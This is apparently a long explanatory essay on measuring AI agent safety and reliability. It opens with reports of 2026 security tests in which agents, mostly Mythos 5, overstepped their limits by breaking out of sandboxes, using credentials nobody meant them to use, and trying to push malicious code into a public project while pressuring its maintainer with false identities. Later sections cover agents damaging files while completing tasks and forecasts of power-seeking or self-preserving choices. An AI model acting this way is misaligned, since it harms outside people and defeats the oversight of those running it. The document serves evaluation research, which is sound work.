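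In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real harm.

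| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% is an average over models that behaved very differently, so it depends on how often AISI used each one. Without Mythos 5, the share would have been one run in 79, or 1.3%. If every run had used Mythos 5, about 25 would have been bad at that model's rate. The absence of bad runs among the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. If they had the same 3% rate as Sol, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no bad runs in 44.

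If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 8% would be about 4% to 15%. But they weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and reused. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had.

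In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. That mistake can't explain every case, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

### Why 8% and 0.004% can both be right

An agent can harm an outside organisation only if it has a way to reach one. The share of runs that go wrong is therefore roughly a product:

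share of bad runs = share with a route to real targets × share of those in which the agent misuses it

In AISI's tests, every run had a route because the testers had provided one. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many had both a usable connection and a task that gave the model a reason to look outside the exercise. Suppose only 141 runs, one in a thousand, had both. Six break-ins would then be about 4% of those runs, which is within AISI's range. The 141 is an invented figure, but it shows that the models could have behaved much the same in both sets of tests even though the reported rates were about 2,000 times apart.

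The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including those that failed, as the most serious ones did. More than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5, the model responsible for most of AISI's cases, while Anthropic's runs covered a much wider mix of models and exercises.

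Testers told the models to break into something and ran them without the filters that customers' versions have, so neither percentage is a rate for public products. Anthropic adds that security exercises favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. It considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI knows of no clear case of similar activity outside testing, but can't yet estimate how likely it is there.

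Ordinary use also has dangers. The agent at PocketOS had no orders to attack anyone, but it too met an obstacle, found a credential that nobody had meant it to use, and used it to continue. Public agents also do far more runs than test agents, so a much lower rate of dangerous actions could still produce more incidents. Neither organisation's data can be used to estimate that rate, because they don't include a count of ordinary runs in which agents had both the access and a reason to misuse it.

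### Counting dangerous models

The claim that some AI systems are dangerous seems most naturally to refer to a share of models. Measuring that share requires separating dangerous models from safe ones, and Anthropic's later experiments show how hard that is. The company simulated the summer's incidents and ran eight of its models through the simulations. In a security exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In other coding tasks, such as software engineering and data work, the model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

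| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A single figure for how dangerous a model is would hide large differences between tests. If one bad run makes a model dangerous, all eight models were dangerous in the security exercise and seven were in the coding work. None of the eight was dangerous in the simulated attack on Hugging Face, where only a model trained to cheat misbehaved. The ranking of the models also changes with the behavior measured. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox but was less likely than four other models to do severe harm in the security exercise.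 Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the security runs.

The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an AI auditor adjusted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run of the security exercise, the model correctly wrote that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The runs are therefore less worrying as evidence about real targets, although Mythos 5 gave the same reason when it was wrong. The fall from 82% to about 30% in the newer models is more informative than either number alone, since Anthropic tested the older and newer models in the same way.

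Other developers have had incidents too. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, lists incidents in which a Meta model compromised another organisation's systems and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a badly configured sandbox to reach outside resources. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company's training, but we can't infer from them what share of the world's models would behave this way, because developers who never search their transcripts won't find incidents to disclose.

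### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the instructions made it reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise, and it saw no sign that any model had a goal of its own. An isolated network would also have prevented all the break-ins, regardless of the models' reasoning.

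Some outside experts attribute such incidents mainly to the people running the tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the summer's incidents had different causes, but in each one nobody had been monitoring the agents properly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He argued that developers still can't stop agents from taking unauthorised routes, despite having enormous financial reasons to do so.

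By September, Anthropic had largely withdrawn its first judgement. It said it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reading of evidence and partly to recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The replays support this view, especially the difference between what Mythos 5 recognised in the evidence during its run and what copies of it later recognised in the same evidence.

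Training also seems to have made a difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. It released the other version because staff found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

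Whether the behaviour counts as misalignment depends partly on the definition. The models were pursuing the goal they had been given, which was to find the flag, but the amount of harm they would do to reach it was unintended. If misalignment means only having the wrong goals, these cases don't qualify. But a harmful tendency that recurs across replays is quite different from a muddled date, and correcting the network settings does not remove it.

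AISI's tests are the best evidence that the settings weren't the whole cause, because nobody at AISI had left a connection open by mistake. They also show that a flaw in a model can reappear when another organisation runs it. Anthropic stopped its own security tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, but the unsanctioned actions at AISI, most of them by Mythos 5, began two days later.

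## Measuring how reliably agents work

The security tests of summer 2026 counted runs in which an agent did something dangerous. Developers far more often publish a success rate, which is the share of a benchmark's fixed set of tasks that an agent completes. Researchers tend to do the same, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that this rate too often comes from a single run.

A success rate is a poor measure of an agent's reliability because it counts all failures equally. Suppose two hotel agents each handle 90% of requests correctly, but when they fail, one tells the manager that it couldn't find the booking and the other refunds the wrong guest. The rate also doesn't show which requests go wrong. If an agent always fails on group bookings, the owner can send those to the manager, but if it fails on a random tenth of requests, the owner has to check everything.

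### One success or eight in a row

Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only about a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

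The first measure, pass@k, suits a programmer who can run an agent eight times, test the results and keep the best one. It doesn't suit a hotel issuing refunds, which can't make eight attempts and keep the best. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work on business software, leaves out pass@k because success after repeated retries doesn't match how people would use the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both measures also assume every attempt starts from the same state. Testers can reset a practice database between attempts, but a hotel whose agent has deleted the bookings can't simply try again.

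The all-k measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o passed 61% of τ-bench tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. Newer models show a similar gap on harder work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks that required completing an auditor's spreadsheet from a company's files, and ran each task eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its runs but passed all eight on only 44% of the tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 66% and 31%.

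These all-eight figures are much higher than the formula predicts. With the same 69% chance of success on every task, Opus 5.5 would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of tasks. Its failures must have clustered on particular tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that such hidden differences between tasks always raise the all-k rate and lower the at-least-one rate. In the extreme case, if an agent always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest, both rates are 90% however many times it repeats each request.

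The 44% applies to one task repeated eight times, whereas an accountant is more likely to give the agent eight different tasks. If those are a random selection of similar work, the chance that the agent passes all eight is back to about 5%, because success on one task no longer makes success on the next more likely.

Measuring repeated success also doesn't distinguish an erratic agent from one that makes the same mistake every time. An agent that always misreads "3/4" as 4 March, for example, is consistent but wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on medical records, therefore also measures how often every attempt gives the same wrong answer. Consistent mistakes are easier to reproduce and fix than erratic ones, but rerunning the agent and comparing its answers won't reveal them.

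### How errors add up over long tasks

Errors also accumulate within a single task. Each audit spreadsheet had about ten graded checks and passed only if it satisfied all of them, so Opus 5.5's pass rate was 69% even though it satisfied 96% of the checks. If the checks were independent, a 96% success rate on each of ten would give a pass rate of about 65%.

An agent that gets each step right with probability s, and can't recover from a mistake, completes n steps with probability s^n. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, it can make a mistake only about once in 10,000 steps. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, but if it notices and corrects nine mistakes in ten, it completes them 90% of the time.

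Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to measurements by METR. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then:

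S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

In Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise.

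The model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than a fifth of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would predict less than 1% for the 12-hour tasks. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord noted that combining results from people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

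In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The next month, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

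METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for a success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the curve's steepness. The table applies all three curves to a hypothetical agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
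|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 155 minutes | 7 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 73 minutes | 25 seconds | 35% |
| Log-logistic with β = 1 | 120 minutes | 5 minutes | 33% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well. The two curves give similar horizons at a 50% success rate, where there is plenty of data, but differ most at 99%, which is closer to the reliability a hotel needs. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

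The evidence that failure rates decline within a task is also weaker than it looked. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same apparent decline even if the failure rate is constant within each task. For example, if an agent has a 10% chance of failing per minute on hard tasks and a 1% chance on easy ones, nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. The overall success rate therefore falls quickly at first and then slowly, which makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

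METR ran most tasks several times, and Zhao used the agreement between runs to separate differences among tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task. Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and some evidence that it rises for some leading models. But the method assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own.

Zhao tested that assumption by giving two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. The first 24 steps were identical in the short and long versions. Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. The other model showed a larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half on gpt-oss-20b, came from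 the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

In these experiments, making the task longer made the same step harder, an effect that none of the three curves includes. Arithmetic chains are very different from agents' usual work, so the size of the effect may differ there. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting a long job may therefore help if someone can verify the result at each break.

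The constant-rate model remains a useful approximation for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but it poorly predicts how often an agent fails at short, routine jobs, which make up most of the hotel's work. A time horizon also measures only whether the agent finishes, so giving up after three hours and deleting the database count as the same failure.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more than whether agents complete tasks. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

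The models worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words. In separate runs, they made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of the data, and rephrased each request in five ways. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. An AI judge checked the records for broken rules.

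| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost | Low outcome consistency for all models |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faults, new formats and rephrased requests | Most models handled faults and new formats well, but rephrasing still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Confidence became more accurate on average, but still often failed to separate successes from failures |
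| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Recent leading models broke far fewer rules |

The measure of outcome consistency is strict. A task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², so in five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more from run to run. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

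The robustness results are surprising because the models handled broken tools better than reworded customer requests. If the hotel's agent understands "cancel my booking" but not "I won't be coming after all", a test that uses only one wording for each request won't reveal the problem.

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The customer service tasks in τ-bench are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier, but the study can't rule out other causes.

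Safety improved more clearly. On τ-bench, the judge looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and cases where a customer talked the agent out of its policy. The newest leading models had the fewest violations, and severe ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

### What the safety score hides

Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and severity of violations in one score:

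safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given violation)

The first term, P(violation), is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule. The second is the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, with minor violations scored 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and severe ones 1. The two terms are multiplied, as in the formula for expected harm, but severity is measured on a fixed scale instead of in pounds.

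An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits severe violations in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99). Over 10,000 tasks, the first agent might miss 400 identity checks without consequence, while the second might expose 100 customers' data. Most owners would strongly prefer the first agent.

The scale also caps how much a violation can count. A severe violation counts four times as much as a minor one, whether it costs £1,000 or £10 billion. That may be reasonable for comparing airline agents whose worst mistakes are of similar size, but the score can't represent tail risk.

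Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because averaging would hide severe violations, which are rare. If safety were a fourth component with equal weight, a fall in safety from 1.0 to 0.9 would lower the average by only 0.025, and an equal rise in consistency would cancel it out. They prefer to treat any deterioration in safety as a separate constraint. High consistency then can't offset broken rules, but the safety score itself can still hide rare, severe violations. To see those, an owner needs the number of violations at each level of severity, which the study also reports.

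### Completing the task and causing damage

An agent can also cause harm while succeeding at its task. ToolEmu (2023), an early test of unsafe tool use, had one language model imitate the tools that another was using, so that researchers could try dangerous situations without real consequences. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. Reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be realistic. Those models are long out of date, but newer tests still find plenty of harm.

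*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but damages something else. In one example, a user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and doesn't add them again if the user runs it twice. The agent meets both requirements by emptying the first file after copying it, although the user never asked it to change that file.

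Two pieces of code check the result of each run, one for whether the agent did the requested work and one for whether it caused a particular kind of damage. On average, four leading agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. The other 58% were harmful successes, in which the agent did the work but also caused the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of harmful success, at 51%, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 54%, Claude Opus 5 at 56% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 72%.

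To build the test, Chen and colleagues had a model repeatedly reword ordinary tasks until an agent completed one while causing harm, then chose the 150 best examples from 1,046. The 58% is a rate on tasks selected for being dangerous, so these figures don't mean that agents cause damage in half of ordinary jobs. The more informative result is that each of the four stronger models also caused harm on many of the wordings that had led weaker models to do so. The stronger models had a high completion rate, so a user who checked only the requested work would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

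Other tests examine different causes of failure. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives computer-operating agents instructions that seem harmless but lead to harm that becomes apparent only as the agents work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines what happens when someone wrongly tells an agent that its finished work is faulty. In one case, an agent recognised that removing a setting would disable a website's secure connection, but removed it anyway and caused an outage. A hotel guest who mistakenly insists to an AI agent that a correct booking is wrong could cause a similar problem without intending any harm.

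The choice of test can change which model looks safest. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and ran twelve models on four of them. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between the four rankings was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered different dangers, including harmful requests and hidden instructions in documents. But a good result on one benchmark was little reason to expect a good result on another.

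### Whether better models will solve the problem

Two models with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in consistency. In the audit tasks, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were only three percentage points apart on single runs but 13 points apart when success required all eight runs to be correct, although with 45 tasks some of that difference may be chance. A model that completed every task correctly would also be perfectly consistent, and it would be right to express complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, but they argue that current models are far from it and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

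The objection is stronger than this answer implies, because some of the reliability measures are designed to remove the effect of accuracy. Suppose rephrased requests lower one agent's success rate from 50% to 45% and another's from 90% to 81%. Both agents keep nine-tenths of their accuracy, so both score 0.9 for robustness, but the first fails on 55% of the rephrased requests and the second on only 19%. The number of failures, which is what matters to the hotel's guests, can therefore fall a lot while the reliability score stays flat. The fall in rule violations also suggests that newer models can become safer as well as more capable.

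The objection relies on too narrow an idea of capability. An agent can score close to 100% on a benchmark that checks only the requested work and still empty files that nobody asked it to touch, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' test did. Greater capability would solve the reliability problem only if developers also trained and tested models to avoid changes nobody requested.

Owners may also use the improvement to give agents more freedom. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable when nobody does. If a new model halves the failure rate and the owner then stops requiring the manager's approval, more mistakes may reach guests.

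### Weaknesses of the measurements

τ-bench has only 26 usable tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of a model's score. Errors in a benchmark can also distort measures other than accuracy. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks, the models' predictability scores improved noticeably, although the models hadn't changed.

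The AI judge can also introduce errors by missing a violation or reporting one that didn't happen. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using code to check for damage, so anyone can repeat the test and get the same verdict from the same files. But each check detects only one kind of damage. An agent that leaves the checked file intact but deletes another could still count as safe, whereas a judge that reads the whole record might notice the deletion.

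Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another might have produced different results. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate the model and harness together. They gave 100 tasks to each of two complete agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, which completed 31% and 25%. The uncertainty was too large to show that either was better. On 23 tasks they examined more closely, each agent fully completed 26%. NanoBot partly completed another 17%, while OpenClaw had no partial successes. Their records don't fully identify the model settings, so the harness may not explain this difference.

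The harness could matter more for safety than these completion rates suggest. If the hotel's harness holds large refunds for approval, the same model with the same bad judgement will send fewer wrong refunds. A test that leaves out this control would therefore overstate the danger at this hotel, while including it would understate the danger at a hotel without one.

Each model attempts 26 τ-bench tasks five times, which gives 130 ordinary runs. These are enough to notice an agent that regularly charges the wrong amount, but far too few to reveal a severe violation that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Spot checks of training episodes have the same limitation.

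## Estimating the chance of rare, severe failures

If an agent completes those 130 τ-bench runs without a severe violation, its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. An agent that fails in a share p of runs has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that severe violations occur in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 runs without one. If one run does have a severe violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs.

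*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its rate is one in 1,000. The paper warns that this can make side effects that nobody observed look more common than they are. The rule gives the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

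### Ultra-high reliability

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours under the 3/n rule, or 340,000 years on one machine. The target isn't excessive, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. This figure covers only one of the many critical systems on each aircraft.

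Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. Their target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, was ten times stricter. At that rate, one machine would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and even 10,000 machines running together would take 114 years.

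Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by watching how fast a program improves. They run it until it fails, fix the bug, run it again and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, each repair removed roughly three-quarters of the remaining failure rate, so on that trend the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so they take longer to find. For the six programs in the data, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

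Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a clean test. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. A tester who wants the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours must already have observed a billion. Anyone who claims more after a short test is relying on earlier beliefs about the program, which may be sound but which the test did little to support.

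Testing can take far less time when software rarely makes critical decisions, as is the case for some agents. Butler and Finelli's figures assume software that makes ten decisions a second, as a flight control system does. If a program makes one critical decision a day and a tester can try each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3. An agent that authorises one large payment a day resembles this slower program, though it may take ten seconds to decide. The expected wait would then be about 130 years when testing one copy, or about seven weeks when testing 1,000 copies in parallel.

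### A million copies at once

A million copies of an agent could log 3 billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten machines, which is no longer true. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They now worry more about whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the part that decides whether each result is correct.

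A million copies of the same software would test it as well as one copy running a million times as long if each copy received its own random selection of real tasks. But copies running at the same time share the same circumstances. Suppose an event that makes every copy of an agent fail happens about once in ten years. A four-month test has only about a 3% chance of including it. The agent would very probably complete 3 billion hours without failing, even though its failure rate is more than 10,000 times the aviation target.

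The test also has to resemble the agent's real work. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that the same operating system could be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. A tester who invents a million hotel guests must decide how many write a date as "3/4" and how many insist that a correct booking is wrong. Rare failures tend to occur in unusual situations, and testers are least likely to know how often those arise.

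Nobody can read 3 billion hours of records either, so software has to check them. If the software doesn't detect cancellations on the wrong date, the test provides no evidence about how often they happen, however long it runs.

Counting failures in real use avoids the invented guests, but it can take a long time. The 100,000 imaginary agents together make 100 million tool calls a day, or 3 billion in a month. If none of those calls went badly wrong, the upper bound would be one failure per billion calls, which is still one every ten days across all the agents. The imagined £10 billion error occurs once in 100 billion calls. Ruling out that rate would take about eight years without such an error, and changing the agents during that time would weaken the evidence.

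### Extrapolating from the worst queries

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was good or bad, so it counts a near miss as a success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the near misses to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more queries. The method has four steps.

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. The direct way is to request many answers to the same query and count the bad ones.
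2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest marks the top 1% and the highest marks the top 0.1%. Plot the logarithm of each share against its score and fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in service. Convert the score at that point back into a probability, exp(−exp(−score)). This is the forecast for the worst query.

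For example, suppose the tenth-worst query in a test of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of a bad answer, and the worst has a chance of one in 10,000 (10^−4). Moving to a tenfold smaller share of queries has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. On a straight line, each further tenfold step does the same. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have about a 1-in-460 chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, even though the test itself might well have produced no bad answers.

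The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the plot in step 3 approaches a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type, but they justify the assumption mainly by how well the forecasts work.

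They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average.

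Underestimating the chance of a failure is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can falsely reassure a developer. The straight-line method gave too low a probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it tends to overestimate the danger.

Many low-risk queries can together be dangerous, as can the single worst query. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

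In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence or keyword, instead of requesting many answers. In a smaller experiment with answers the model actually generated, the forecasts flagged 75% of the cases in which the worst query later produced harmful answers more than half the time. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Those forecasts were accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently with real tools.

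The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Models in service handle billions of queries a day, so a developer with 1,000 test queries would have to extend the line about a thousand times further than anyone has checked. The ten points that determine the line also vary from one test to the next. A hotel could use the method by running its agent in a sandbox many times on each of 1,000 emails, but it would first have to choose which behaviour to count. If it counted wrong cancellations, the forecast would cover only those.

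### Sampling from a deliberately worse model

The first step requires many attempts when p is small. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will probably produce none, and the query will look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of attempts needed by using importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events.

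They first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes, for instance by weakening the pattern associated with refusing a request. This version gives harmful answers much more often. They collect its answers and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

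Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so together they count as 0.05 of one. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one harmful answer in 10,000 for the original model.

Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests and five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Importance sampling produced estimates similar to those from 10,000 ordinary answers, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

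The comparison is weaker for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary answers don't measure them well either. If ten of the 10,000 are harmful, the true rate could be from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answers in ordinary sampling. Some of their estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, which no practical amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

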